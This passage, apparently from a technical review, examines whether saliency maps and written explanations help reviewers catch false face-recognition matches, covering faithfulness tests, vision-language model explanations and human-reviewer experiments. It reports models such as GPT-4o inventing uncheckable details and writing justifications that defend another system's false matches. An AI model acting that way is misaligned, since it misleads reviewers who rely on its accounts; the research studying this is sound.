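The most common tests are deletion and insertion. In a deletion test, researchers remove pixels in the order the map ranks them, highest first, and measure the system's accuracy after each step. With a faithful map, accuracy falls quickly, so the area under the curve is small. In an insertion test, they add the pixels to a blank image in the same order, and a large area is better. The results below, from Lu and colleagues, are percentages for ArcFace on LFW.

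| Method | Similarity maps: deletion | Similarity maps: insertion | Dissimilarity maps: deletion | Dissimilarity maps: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, adapted | 50.0 | 68.9 | – | – |
| xSSAB | 27.0 | 83.7 | 48.1 | 93.4 |
| FGGB | 25.7 | 84.4 | 45.0 | 93.1 |
| xFace | 25.5 | 87.1 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| CorrRISE | 23.4 | 87.2 | 79.6 | 90.2 |

CorrRISE and xFace do slightly better on similarity maps but much worse on deletion for dissimilarity maps. Lu and colleagues explain that two different faces usually already have a low score, so covering part of one hardly changes the score. They improved CorrRISE by adding a second comparison, in which the covered areas keep the first face and the second face fills in the rest. This lowered the deletion figure from 79.6 to 63.7, which is still much worse than the gradient methods achieve.

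FAME only slightly outperforms CorrRISE on similarity maps. When Zhang and Günther compared frontal photographs with profiles using their deepest network, FAME scored 55.8 on deletion and 96.2 on insertion, and CorrRISE scored 56.3 and 96.1. On the most distant surveillance images, CorrRISE did better on deletion and FAME on insertion. These figures are not comparable with those in the table because they come from different photographs and networks.

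The results also depend on how researchers run the test. Lu and colleagues blurred every map first, because gradient maps consist of scattered points and tend to get unbalanced scores without blurring. When Ozturk and colleagues measured the similarity score instead of accuracy, xSSAB scored about the same on insertion as a random order of pixels (0.660 against 0.658). By the same measure, xFace scored 0.787 and RRFNet-28 scored 0.822. But RRFNet-28 is a different recognition network, while the other maps used ArcFace, and Lu and colleagues caution against comparing such scores directly across networks.

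Covering pixels also creates images unlike any real face. Zhang and Günther note that black squares add sharp edges, which the network may treat as features, and that blurring may leave information behind. Accuracy might therefore fall partly because of the covering itself. The test may also favour CorrRISE and xFace, because they also make their maps by covering pixels.

Lu and colleagues test similarity maps on mated pairs and dissimilarity maps on non-mated pairs. They don't test similarity maps of two different people, which a reviewer looking for false matches would see most often.

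#### The inpainting game

Williford, May and Byrne (2020), in *Explainable Face Recognition*, designed a test in which the right answer is known in advance. They used software to redraw one region of a person's face, such as the nose, to create a lookalike. The method being tested gets a photograph of the person, a second photograph of the same person, and the lookalike made from the second. It must highlight what makes the first photograph match the second rather than the lookalike, and the only correct answer is the redrawn region.

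The researchers started with 3,648 such triplets of 95 people, covering eight face regions. They excluded any in which the network couldn't tell the person from the lookalike, which left 543 for their ResNet-101 network. To score a map, they replaced the highlighted pixels in the first photograph with pixels from an altered version of it, and checked whether the network now recognised the lookalike. They also limited how much of the unaltered face the map could highlight by mistake.

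| Method | Identity changed, up to 1% wrongly highlighted | Identity changed, up to 5% wrongly highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| DISE | 43.8% | 81.6% |
| Subtree EBP | 27.4% | 79.2% |
| Contrastive EBP | 13.2% | 45.4% |

DISE covers up small areas of the first photograph, while the two EBP methods trace activity through the network. Williford and colleagues developed DISE and Subtree EBP themselves. With a tight limit on wrong highlights, even DISE found enough of the altered region in fewer than half of the triplets. Subtree EBP did particularly badly on eyebrows (6.5% at the 1% limit), apparently because the network doesn't represent them separately from the eyes.

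Williford and colleagues used three images because maps made from two are rather uninformative. They nearly always highlight the eyes and nose, whoever the people are. In a candidate list, the second candidate could serve as the third image, and the map would show why the system ranked the first candidate higher. This would be more useful to a detective than a map made from two images. But Williford and colleagues also note that real lookalikes seldom differ in one compact feature, so the test is easier than telling them apart in practice.

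#### Patch-LFW

Huber and colleagues designed their test, Patch-LFW, to cause system errors. They pasted 27 randomly placed squares of 16 × 16 pixels into one photograph of each LFW pair. In non-mated pairs, the squares came from the other face in the pair, which raised the system's similarity score. In mated pairs, they came from a different person. With the threshold unchanged, ArcFace's false match rate rose from 0.5% to 66.0%, and its false non-match rate rose from 0.5% to 60.6%.

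The researchers then used each map to decide which pixels to restore first. If a map correctly marks the pasted squares, the errors should disappear quickly and the area under the error curve should be small. On ArcFace's false matches, restoring pixels in random order gave an area of 13.0. xSSAB reduced it to 8.3, and the three versions of xFace reduced it to between 4.6 and 6.9. One of xCos's two kinds of map gave 9.3, and the other gave 15.3, which is worse than random.

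These results suggest that xFace and xSSAB can locate the cause of a false match when that cause is an exact copy of part of the other face. A real lookalike has no pasted squares, and removing the resemblance would mean changing the person's face.

### Patterns that a regional map can't show

A map may correctly show that the nose mattered without showing what about it mattered. A reviewer will probably think of its shape, but the network may have used fine texture that people can't see.

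Huber and Damer (2024), in *Beyond Spatial Explanations*, look for such patterns by separating a photograph into frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and shading, and high frequencies carry details that change from one pixel to the next. Their method applies a Fourier transform to both photographs, rewriting each as a sum of waves. It then removes one band of frequencies, converts the photographs back and compares them again. The influence of band $b$ is the change in the score, $|S - S_b|$, and a bar chart shows the influence of each band.

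On two recognition networks, removing frequency bands in order of influence increased errors faster than removing them at random, so the charts reflect what the networks use. In the matching pairs that Huber and Damer show, low and middle frequencies (1 to 28) had the most influence, and the highest (40 to 56) had little. When they reduced the photographs' resolution, the influence shifted further towards low frequencies.

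These examples are mildly reassuring because they give no sign that most matches depend on invisible detail, but they are too few to rule it out. The charts also don't show where on the face a frequency mattered, and Huber and Damer intend them to supplement regional maps. They cite Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who conclude more pessimistically that if a model relies on patterns people can't understand, an explanation can't be both faithful to the model and meaningful to people.

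### Faithful maps of wrong matches

A faithful map of a false match should mostly show similarity, because the system found the faces similar. The weights in FGGB make this clear. Added together, they equal the score minus the threshold:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(a_k - \frac{t}{N}\right) = S - t$$

This total is positive for every declared match, correct or not, and contains no information about who the people really are.

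Lu and colleagues show two false matches between people who look very alike. CorrRISE highlighted the nose and mouth as similar and found no strongly dissimilar region. The colours were weaker than for photographs of the same person, but a reviewer who sees only the false match cannot make that comparison. Written explanations have the same weakness. *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (2026) describes a confident false match for which the models listed real similarities between the two people.

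Both papers by Lu and colleagues propose similarity maps to explain a match and dissimilarity maps to explain a non-match. If deployers followed these definitions strictly, a reviewer checking a false match would see only the reasons for accepting it and miss the most useful evidence, the differences between the images. Showing both maps would at least give the reviewer somewhere to look for differences, though CorrRISE and xFace are least reliable at highlighting them.

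Blurring the highlighted regions doesn't distinguish false matches from true ones. When Ozturk and colleagues blurred the most important regions, usually the nose and eyes, scores fell sharply for image pairs of different people, with a similar fall for pairs of the same person.

Maps are more promising when the system has matched something other than the face. In one candidate list that Lu and colleagues examined, the fourth and fifth candidates resembled the person in the search photograph mainly in their glasses. A reviewer who saw this would have good reason to discount them. Deletion tests can't show whether reviewers actually do so, which would require experiments with people.

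For lookalikes, a second recognition network may help more than a better map. Lu and colleagues show a pair of different people that ArcFace matched and another network, AdaFace, correctly rejected. The ArcFace map showed strong similarity and hardly any difference, while the AdaFace map showed clear differences. But AdaFace's rejection was already a warning, and a deployer could get it without making a map.

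## Explaining a match in words

A sentence such as "the noses match, but the eyes differ" is easier to read than a saliency map but also easier to fake, because a language model can write a convincing paragraph about two faces without knowing how the recognition system compared them. What a reviewer can learn from the text depends on the information the model received.

| Design | What the model receives | What the text is evidence of |
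|---|---|---|
| Region to text | A table of how much each facial region affected the score | What the recognition system computed, if the table is faithful and the text agrees with it |
| Justifying a result | The photographs and another system's score or decision | How someone could defend that result |
| Independent comparison | The photographs alone | A second opinion about the faces |

Methods that justify a result and methods that make an independent comparison both require a vision-language model, which takes images as input and produces text. Only region-to-text methods start from the recognition system's own computation.

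### Turning a table into sentences

The method in *Found in Translation* covers facial regions to measure how each one affects the score, as in *Bridging Human Concepts and Computer Vision for Explainable Face Verification*. It weights the results and lists them in a table, with positive values for regions that raised the score and negative values for those that lowered it. A language model then receives the table and the score, but not the photographs, and writes a short explanation.

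In one example the score is 64%, and the table lists ten regions, from −0.0041 for the area below the right eye to 0.0010 for the right side of the nose. The researchers gave this table to three small language models, and all three made mistakes when describing it in prose. Zephyr classified nine regions as similar or dissimilar and got one wrong. Beagle named five and reversed the labels on three. CodeLlama listed the eyes as different and, one sentence later, as similar.

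In a survey of 61 people, about 44% preferred Beagle's text, the most popular, and about 24% preferred Zephyr's, the least popular. The survey measured preference, not whether people had noticed the mistakes. Even Zephyr's text left out the size of each effect. It described the area below the right eye and the right cheek only as dissimilar, although the first had 41 times the value of the second.

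A safer design limits the language model to repeating what is in the table. *From Pixels to Words* (DeAndres-Tame, Faisal and colleagues, 2024) ranks nine facial regions from 1 (most important) to 5, using saliency maps of ArcFace's results. A script turns these ranks, the score, the decision and a confidence value into sentences. The language model BERT then searches those sentences for answers to users' questions.

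The researchers checked 144 conversations by hand. The chatbot's answers about the system's confidence were always correct, and its answers about the most important feature were correct 87% of the time. When asked for the decision, it defined the word "decision" instead in 31% of cases, but a more precise follow-up question always got the right answer.

These checks show whether the answers agree with the table, but the table itself can be unreliable. For one pair that included a masked face, two of the four saliency methods ranked the left eyebrow most important and the other two ranked it least important. One method gave all nine regions a 5. A chatbot that names the left eyebrow as the most important feature hides this disagreement.

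DeAndres-Tame and colleagues suggest that users can easily spot a wrong decision from low confidence or odd reasoning. A close lookalike may produce neither.

### Justifying another system's decision

In *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, about each of 200 pairs of LFW photographs that AdaFace had already classified. AdaFace was right on 100 pairs and made 50 false matches and 50 false non-matches on the rest.

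The researchers worded their request to GPT-4o in three ways. In the first, they gave AdaFace's score and decision and asked why the faces belonged to the same person, or to different people if AdaFace had rejected the pair. In the second, they gave the score, attributed it to an unnamed face recognition model and asked for an explanation. In the third, they mentioned no other system and asked whether the two images showed the same person. The table shows how often GPT-4o reached the right conclusion.

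| AdaFace's result | Score and decision supplied | Score supplied | Neither supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| False match | 6 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| False non-match | 10 of 50 | 38 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Correct | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

When GPT-4o was given AdaFace's decision, its explanations supported 44 of the 50 false matches, partly because the question was worded as if the decision were correct. But its responses still supported 38 false matches when it was given only a score and was not asked to defend a decision.

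GPT-4o's reasons changed with its conclusion. For one false match, it explained AdaFace's decision by saying that the eye spacing, nose shape and lip proportions aligned. When it saw the same two photographs without a score, it listed eye spacing and nose width among the differences. It also described how AdaFace had reached its result, but this could only be a guess because GPT-4o had received only the photographs, a score and the system's name.

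When GPT-4o wrote a text defending a false match, the text often included real differences between the faces, such as eye spacing, jaw width or skin texture. A reviewer who read these details might reject the match despite the text's conclusion.

### Invented and uncheckable details

A model can give unreliable reasons for a correct conclusion. In *MLLM-based Textual Explanations for Face Comparison*, Sony, Jain and Ross (2026) tested vision-language models on 10,000 pairs from IJB-S, a dataset with surveillance images and extreme head poses. Half the pairs showed the same person. In one of these, the person appeared in profile in one photograph and from the front in the other. GPT-4o correctly declared a match, citing similar noses, ears, eyebrows and eye shapes. It then noted that the difference in angle affected how visible the nose was, which undermined one of its reasons.

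Sony and colleagues found that correct decisions frequently came with details that were invented or impossible to check, though they did not count how often this happened. Numbers can make such details more persuasive. In one text they collected from xAI's Grok-4, the ratio of nose width to height is about 0.55 for one person and 0.65 for the other, and their crow's feet differ by about 20%. The model correctly classified them as different people, but a reviewer can't confirm such figures by eye. Another text cited AdaFace's score of 0.2374 as evidence of two different people, although AdaFace had classified the pair as a match at that score.

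Sony, Jain and Ross also tested whether information from dedicated face recognition systems would help. They supplied either similarity scores alone or scores with decisions at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.01%.

| System | Mated pairs correct | Non-mated pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with scores | 69.0% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4o with scores and decisions | 75.1% | 98.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash with scores and decisions | 95.9% | 91.2% |
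| Commercial face recognition system alone | 99.69% | 100% |

Seeing the decisions of face recognition systems made GPT-4o more accurate, but it still answered "uncertain" for many mated pairs. It would probably have done better by copying one of those systems, such as AdaFace, which recognised about 93% of mated IJB-S pairs at the same FMR in the 2025 study. More accurate answers also didn't consistently come with better-grounded reasons. GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash are old models, and newer ones may invent less.

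### A likelihood ratio for a text

Sony, Jain and Ross also proposed a way to measure how strongly a text supports a match. It applies the likelihood ratio to the wording of an explanation instead of to a similarity score:

1. GPT-4o receives 13,200 pairs of photographs, half of them mated, together with the correct answers, and writes an explanation for each pair. The researchers discard 23 undecided texts.
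2. Another model converts each text into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, shortens the lists while keeping 97% of the variation between them.
4. The researchers fit one distribution, $P_0$, to the texts about mated pairs and another, $P_1$, to the texts about non-mated pairs. Each is a mixture of four bell-shaped clouds.
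5. For a new pair, the model writes an explanation without knowing the correct answer. Steps 2 and 3 turn it into a shorter list $z$, and the likelihood ratio $\Lambda$ and a score $S$ between 0 and 1 follow:

$$\Lambda(z) = \frac{P_0(z)}{P_1(z)}, \qquad S = \frac{\Lambda(z)}{1+\Lambda(z)}$$

If wording like this is nine times as common for mated pairs as for non-mated pairs, $\Lambda$ is 9 and $S$ is 0.9. If the fitted distributions are accurate, $S$ is the probability that the pair is mated, but only when half of all pairs are mated.

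The measure uses only the text. The training texts include GPT-4o's conclusion as well as its reasons, so a new text that ends in "match" will tend to resemble the texts about mated pairs even if every detail in it is invented. The researchers therefore call the measure a proxy for reliability, not a test of whether the photographs support the text.

If the model had seen the recognition system's decision when it wrote the explanation, the decision probably influenced the text, which then doesn't count as separate evidence.

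The researchers also measured how distinct the texts about mated pairs were from those about non-mated pairs, on a scale from 0 (heavy overlap) to 1 (perfect separation). GPT-4o's texts reached 0.22 without outside help, 0.18 with similarity scores from six networks, and 0.25 with those networks' decisions as well. The paper's discussion says the similarity scores improved separation, but on their own they reduced it by all five of the paper's measures. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the correct answers, its texts still reached only 0.30.

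### Asking for a second opinion

GPT-4o's 200 correct answers without AdaFace's score may overstate the benefit of an independent comparison. Some of AdaFace's errors on LFW were easy to notice, because face detection had failed or, in one case, the image contained a different person. LFW also consists of public photographs, which may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

Sony and colleagues then chose harder pairs from IJB-S: 2,000 mated pairs with low AdaFace scores and 2,000 non-mated pairs that AdaFace had wrongly matched. GPT-4o recognised 81% of the mated pairs and rejected 68% of the non-mated ones, counting as errors the 221 pairs it declined to score. Grok-4 recognised 91% but rejected only 26%. These rates give a $d'$ of about 1.3 for GPT-4o and 0.7 for Grok-4. In the study by Edakoth and colleagues, untrained reviewers had a $d'$ of 1.24 on the hardest false matches, though the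 photographs were different.

Both models beat AdaFace overall on these pairs, but the set included 2,000 of AdaFace's own false matches, so AdaFace could not have done well. On a broader sample of 4,489 mated and 20,000 randomly chosen non-mated pairs, combining either model's scores with AdaFace's did not improve performance. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, likewise found that general models lag behind specialised ones when recognition must be highly precise.

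#### Combining several models

*Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* tests whether combining the outputs of several vision-language models works better than using one model. Four openly available models compared 200,000 LFW pairs, half of them mated, and gave each pair a score and a justification. The researchers then passed the scores of two models to a third, with or without the photographs and justifications, in 48 combinations. The table compares the most accurate combination with simpler alternatives.

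| System | Error rate where FMR and FNMR are equal | Mated pairs missed at an FMR of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| MagFace, a dedicated face recognition network | 5.57% | 6.2% |
| Gemma alone | 1.30% | 21.4% |
| Gemma with two other models' scores | 1.08% | 27.6% |
| Gemma with their scores and justifications | 1.06% | 30.5% |

The justifications hardly changed the equal error rate. At the stricter threshold, the combination with the lowest equal error rate missed nearly five times as many mated pairs as MagFace. One likely reason is that the vision-language models mostly gave scores in steps of 0.05, which left few strict thresholds to choose from.

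Gemma's lead at the looser threshold is doubtful too, because the dedicated networks did unusually badly. AdaFace missed 6.1% of mated pairs at an FMR of 0.01% in this study, but less than 1% on LFW in the tests by Sony and colleagues. Some photographs contain several people, and the software may have cropped the wrong face for the dedicated networks, while the vision-language models received whole photographs.

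The researchers assessed the explanations themselves by reading three cases for each model: a correct decision close to the threshold, the most confident false match and the most confident false non-match. They considered whether each explanation referred to visible features, was specific, compared the two faces, expressed appropriate doubt and was free of invented details. They did not publish ratings, so readers can't tell from these cases how common any fault is.

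The most useful justifications revealed that a model had compared the wrong people. In one pair of crowded photographs, Gemma overruled two other models because their justifications showed that they had compared faces other than the main subject's. A reviewer could catch the same mistake by reading the justifications, but not from a low score alone.

#### Training a model to explain

VerLM, the model that Hannan and colleagues trained to write explanations, receives the templates that a face recognition network made from the photographs, not the photographs themselves. This brings it closer to a recognition system's own computation, but it learned its reasons from texts written by the language model Llama. Llama described each face separately and then, given whether the pair was mated, merged the two descriptions into an explanation. The researchers report that human annotators checked the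 results. Even so, one text about two photographs of a woman lists the "level of detail regarding facial hair" as a minor difference, although the descriptions differ in this way and the faces don't.

Hannan and colleagues built two datasets of 79,771 pairs each, one with explanations of about 53 words and the other with about 122. Fewer than one pair in ten was mated. They did not report the accuracy of VerLM's own decisions, but scored its explanations by how closely they resembled Llama's in wording and meaning. On BERTScore, a measure of shared meaning, VerLM scored 0.904 for short explanations, compared with 0.888 for a simpler model. An explanation can score well on such measures and still make no sense. In one example, VerLM described both people as having dark brown hair and a defined jawline, then cited hair colour and facial structure as reasons to think they were different people.

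### Sorting the claims in an explanation

None of these research teams measured how many wrong matches reviewers caught when given the texts. But a reviewer can still check a text against the photographs by sorting its claims into those visible in both images, those that an image contradicts, and those that the images can neither confirm nor rule out.

Suppose a system matches a still from a shop camera to a mugshot. In the still, a man in a cap has turned his head to the left, and the picture is blurred. The explanation lists five similarities:

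| Claim | What the photographs show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both men have a broad nose tip | It is clear in both | Visible |
| Both men are clean-shaven | The man in the mugshot has a beard | Contradicted |
| Both have a scar above the left eyebrow | The cap covers that area in the still | Uncheckable |
| Their eyes are the same distance apart | The turned head distorts the distance | Uncheckable |
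| Both have brown eyes | The still is too blurred to show eye colour | Uncheckable |

The contradicted claim is a reason to distrust the text, but not to reject the match, since a man can grow a beard. If the text had been wrong about a permanent feature, such as the shape of a clearly visible ear, the difference would also be evidence against the match. The uncheckable claims should not count as evidence. A real scar would be the strongest evidence on the list, so the reviewer could look for another frame from the camera that shows the man's forehead.

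The nose is the only feature left. If one person in five has a broad nose tip, the offender is five times as likely as a random stranger to share this feature with the man in the still, so the likelihood ratio is 5. In the earlier police search, where a declared match had a 0.5% chance of being right, a shared broad nose tip would raise that chance to about 2.4%.

But the system selected the candidate for looking like the man in the still, so other false matches would probably have broad noses too. If four in five of them do, the likelihood ratio is only 1.25, and the chance that the match is right rises from 0.5% to about 0.6%.

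## Testing whether explanations help reviewers catch errors

An explanation can describe a system's computation accurately without helping the person who reads it, so experiments with people are needed to test whether explanations help reviewers catch more wrong matches. The most direct experiment would show reviewers saliency maps or written reasons for false matches that a system actually made, and count how many the reviewers catch. No published study appears to have done this.

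Developers have more often asked people which explanations they prefer than tested whether explanations help them catch errors. In the survey for *Found in Translation*, 78% of the 61 respondents preferred its maps of named facial regions to a conventional heatmap, but they did not have to decide whether a match was right. One respondent who disagreed saw no point in translating a system's methods into friendlier terms if the result was less accurate. Knoche, Teepe and colleagues planned in their xFace paper to use its maps to help people with difficult pairs, but the volunteers in Knoche and Rigoll's later study had no help from the system.

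### Experiments with faces

The closest test comes from *Fast and Interpretable Face Identification for Out-Of-Distribution Data Using Vision Transformers* (2023). The researchers added masks and sunglasses to photographs and asked 21 graduate students whether two faces belonged to the same person. Each student judged 15 pairs without help and 15 with each of three kinds of visual explanation.

| What the students saw | Correct answers |
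|---|---|
| The photographs only | 54.6% |
| A heatmap from a conventional network | 69.8% |
| A heatmap from a network that compares the two photographs patch by patch | 74.0% |
| A map from DeepFace-EMD, which pairs up patches of the two faces | 75.2% |

Guessing would have scored about 53%, so the students could barely do the task alone, and gains of 15 to 21 points are large. But the students without maps had no help, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the map from that of knowing the system's answer. A similarity map can reveal that answer, for example by showing strong colours on a matching pair.

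The networks' own accuracy makes this plausible. On a standard set of masked faces, the conventional network got about 71% of pairs right and versions of the patch-comparing network got 70% to 73%, close to what students scored with the networks' heatmaps. The students judged different pairs, so the similarity may be a coincidence. But students who read the network's verdict off the heatmap would have produced the same pattern, and they would have repeated its false matches. The published accuracy figures don't separate out the pairs that the network got wrong.

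In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2023) compared showing people a detector's verdict with showing them a heatmap of the areas it had relied on. They asked 1,260 online participants whether a photograph showed a real person or a computer-generated face. Each participant judged 18 images without help and then another 18 with the verdict, the heatmap, or both.

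Accuracy was about 56% without help. It rose to 59% with the verdict alone, and to 61% when that verdict came from the better of two types of detector. It stayed at about 56% with the heatmap, whether or not the verdict also appeared. Practice can't explain the difference between verdicts and heatmaps, because every group did the assisted images second.

Participants also agreed with the detector more often, but were less accurate, when they saw its verdict and heatmap together than when they saw only the verdict. Boyd and colleagues suggest that seeing which parts of the image the detector had used made people more confident in it. That confidence was misplaced, because the detectors were right on only 50% to 60% of images.

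This is a warning for anyone who plans to put a map beside a declared match, but the task differed in important ways. Participants saw only one photograph, so a highlighted area could not lead them to a difference between two faces. The detectors were also far worse than a commercial face recognition system. Boyd and colleagues suspect that the usefulness of maps depends on the task.

In *Do explanations expose bias?*, Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025) tested whether maps reveal a badly trained system. Forty participants each compared maps from different face recognition networks 32 times. One network was trained on a balanced set of synthetic faces. Two others were trained on sets that showed either the light-skinned or the dark-skinned faces only from the front.

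When dark-skinned faces had been the restricted group, participants chose the fair network 52.8% of the time, no better than chance. When light-skinned faces had been restricted, they chose the biased network 58.1% of the time. Their confidence did not reliably follow the networks' fairness either. Reviewers judge individual matches, and a biased network can be right about a particular pair, so the result matters more to a deployer who hopes that staff will notice from the maps that a product works badly for some groups.

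### Hotel rooms and birds

Of the experiments without faces, *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching* (Wazzan, Wright and colleagues, 2025) most resembles checking a candidate list. It used TraffickCam, a search engine that helps analysts combat human trafficking by identifying hotel rooms in photographs. The software ranks images from a large database by similarity, and the user decides which hotel is correct. The researchers recruited 54 people and gave a randomly chosen half the option of viewing a heatmap that showed which parts of two rooms had raised the similarity score.

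Each person searched for four hotels and scored 1 for listing the correct hotel first, ½ for listing it second, and so on down to 0 for missing it. On the two easy searches, almost everyone scored 1. On the two hard searches, the average score was 0.69 with heatmaps and 0.63 without, but the difference was not statistically significant. Heatmaps had no significant effect on speed or overall confidence either.

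This is weak evidence that heatmaps don't help. Wazzan and colleagues analysed only 45 people, 19 with heatmaps and 26 without. Seven of the nine people they excluded had never opened the heatmap, so the remaining heatmap users may have been unusually interested in it. They had planned for about 50 participants to have an 85% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but a simple comparison of two separate groups would need more than 70 people in each.

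The score also measured finding the right hotel, not rejecting a wrong one. Rooms contain separate objects that a person can check one by one, and these are usually easier to tell apart than two similar noses. In an example from the paper, the heatmap highlights the bed scarves in two different hotels, and a closer look shows that their stripes differ.

An experiment with bird photographs found that explanations can help people reject a classifier's errors. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, showed 355 people a photograph of a bird, the species a classifier had chosen and the classifier's confidence. Some participants also saw similar photographs of the chosen species, and some of these photographs had boxes around the parts that matched, such as a wing or a beak. Half of the classifiers' answers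 were wrong.

The table treats accepting the label like answering "same person", which allows sensitivity ($d'$) and criterion ($c$) to be calculated from the published rates.

| What participants saw besides the bird | Wrong labels rejected | Correct labels accepted | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence | 41% | 90% | 1.05 | −0.75 |
| The same, with similar photographs | 33% | 96% | 1.35 | −1.11 |
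| The same, with matching parts boxed | 53% | 86% | 1.17 | −0.50 |

The boxes raised the share of wrong labels that people rejected by 12 percentage points. Most of this increase came from people being more willing to reject labels in general, since they also rejected more correct ones. Plain photographs had the opposite effect, leading people to accept nearly every label.

Each row used a different classifier, so the errors also differed. To make a fairer comparison, Nguyen and colleagues showed one group the same photographs from the same classifier with the boxes hidden. Overall accuracy was 65.7% without boxes and 69.7% with them, so the boxes themselves seem to have helped. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs of mostly familiar objects, the boxes made no significant difference, and people who saw no explanation did best.

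Even the gain on birds depends on how common errors are. Suppose only 75 of 1,000 labels are wrong and people respond at the rates in the table. Compared with a label alone, boxes would help people catch 9 more errors but would also lead them to reject about 36 more correct labels.

Saliency maps have done less well in this kind of task. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), 320 lay people and 11 experts judged whether an image classifier was right. The maps were no more useful than three similar photographs, and on dog breeds they made performance worse. Several automatic measures of map quality also correlated poorly with people's performance, so a good score on such measures can't replace an experiment with reviewers.

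### Why the results conflict

Experiments in other fields have also had conflicting results. Boyd and colleagues cite work by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which explanations didn't significantly improve decisions and made people more likely to accept a system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made the system's answer easier to check. Senoner and colleagues (2024) found that experts, including factory inspectors and radiologists, did better with heatmaps. Kokje and colleagues describe the evidence as very mixed, with some studies finding improvement, others no effect and others harm.

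A simple model of effort could account for much of this. A reviewer has a reason to check a result carefully if

$$q \times b > k$$

where $q$ is the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the result is wrong, $b$ is the benefit of catching an error, and $k$ is the effort of checking. An explanation can lower $k$ by directing the reviewer to something that is quick to verify. It can also lower $q$, because the mere presence of an explanation may increase trust. Overreliance should fall when the first effect dominates and rise when the second does.

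Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes, where a person can trace a proposed route and see whether it runs into a wall. A factory inspector can look at the spot a heatmap marks and recognise a scratch. Both checks directly test whether the system is right. But when two different people look alike, a heatmap may highlight noses that really are similar, and a reviewer who sees the similarity may become more confident in a false match.

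A match that depends on glasses, or on the wrong person in a crowded photograph, should be easier to recognize as wrong. The model therefore predicts that explanations will help with these errors and do little or nothing for lookalikes. Nobody seems to have tested this on reviewers of face matches.

The setting also affects the balance. A queue at a border leaves less time for careful checking, and *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people rely more on automation under time pressure. Expertise probably reduces this reliance, because a trained examiner knows what to look for once a map has highlighted an ear.

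### Designing a sound trial

A trial should compare at least three versions of the reviewer's screen: the system's result alone, the result with a real explanation, and the result with a placebo explanation. The placebo should look as convincing as the real explanation but contain no information about the pair under review. A placebo saliency map could be the map from another pair with a similar score, aligned to the new faces. A placebo written reason could be a general statement that the system compared the eyes, nose and mouth, because text about another pair would often be visibly wrong.

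The placebo shows whether reviewers benefit from the content of an explanation or just from having something extra to look at. The test still needs a version that shows only the result, because a misleading placebo could make the real explanation look good by comparison. Everything else should stay the same across the three versions, including the recognition software, the face pairs and the moment when the result appears. Random assignment makes the groups comparable.

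These invented results show why the trial should report correct and wrong matches separately:

| Screen | Wrong matches accepted | Correct matches rejected | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result alone | 21% | 10% | 2.09 | −0.24 |
| Result with placebo | 15% | 16% | 2.03 | 0.02 |
| Result with real explanation | 14% | 10% | 2.36 | −0.10 |

The real explanation raises $d'$, while the placebo only raises $c$, so reviewers given the placebo also reject more correct matches. A test that counts only wrong matches would largely miss this difference, because the placebo does almost as well on them as the real explanation.

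The wrong matches should be real errors by the software that reviewers will use. Several earlier experiments relabelled correct results as wrong, and errors made that way may be much easier to spot. A deployer can collect its software's false matches the way Edakoth and colleagues did, then mix them into the reviewers' ordinary cases. It should use images like those in its daily work and make sure nobody acts on a planted match.

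The trial also needs many different pairs, because a map might work well on a few lookalikes and badly on others. Edakoth and colleagues used only 39 pairs, including correct matches.

Errors should be about as rare in the test as they are at work. Mueller and colleagues describe an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed a quarter of non-mated pairs when these made up half of the test, and nearly half when they made up 10%. An explanation that helps volunteers who are alert and expect an error in every second case may not help staff who have just approved a hundred correct matches.

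The main analysis should include every reviewer assigned to a screen, even those who ignored the explanation. The deployer needs to know if many reviewers ignore it. Researchers should also record how long each decision takes, because a reviewer who becomes more accurate by spending twice as long might have improved as much without an explanation.

### How many cases a trial needs

Suppose that reviewers accept 21% of wrong matches with the result alone, and researchers want to detect a reduction to 14%. The 21% is the rate that Edakoth and colleagues measured in their hardest band with the system's answer hidden, so a pilot should check whether it holds when reviewers can see the word "match". With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real reduction of this size, the number of wrong matches that each group must judge is roughly

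$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two acceptance rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk, and 0.84 to the 80% chance. Filling in the rates gives

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.21 \times 0.79 + 0.14 \times 0.86)}{0.07^2} \approx 460$$

A smaller benefit is much harder to detect. Detecting a reduction from 21% to 18% would require about 2,700 judgements of wrong matches in each group.

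Only errors count towards the 460. If 7.5% of results are wrong, as in the experiments by Kokje and colleagues, each group has to review 460 / 0.075, or about 6,100 cases. Three groups need about 18,400, and somewhat more if the researchers tighten the 5% limit to allow for several comparisons. The airport gate in the earlier example wrongly accepts about one traveller in a million, so collecting 460 natural errors would take about 460 million travellers per group. Researchers there would have to plant errors at an unrealistically high rate. They could test two rates, such as 7.5% and 2%, to see whether the benefit shrinks as errors become rarer.

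All of these figures assume independent judgements. In practice each reviewer judges many pairs, and some reviewers are much more lenient than others. Once a lenient reviewer has accepted five wrong matches, a sixth acceptance says little new about the explanation. If each person judges $m$ wrong matches, the required number of judgements grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

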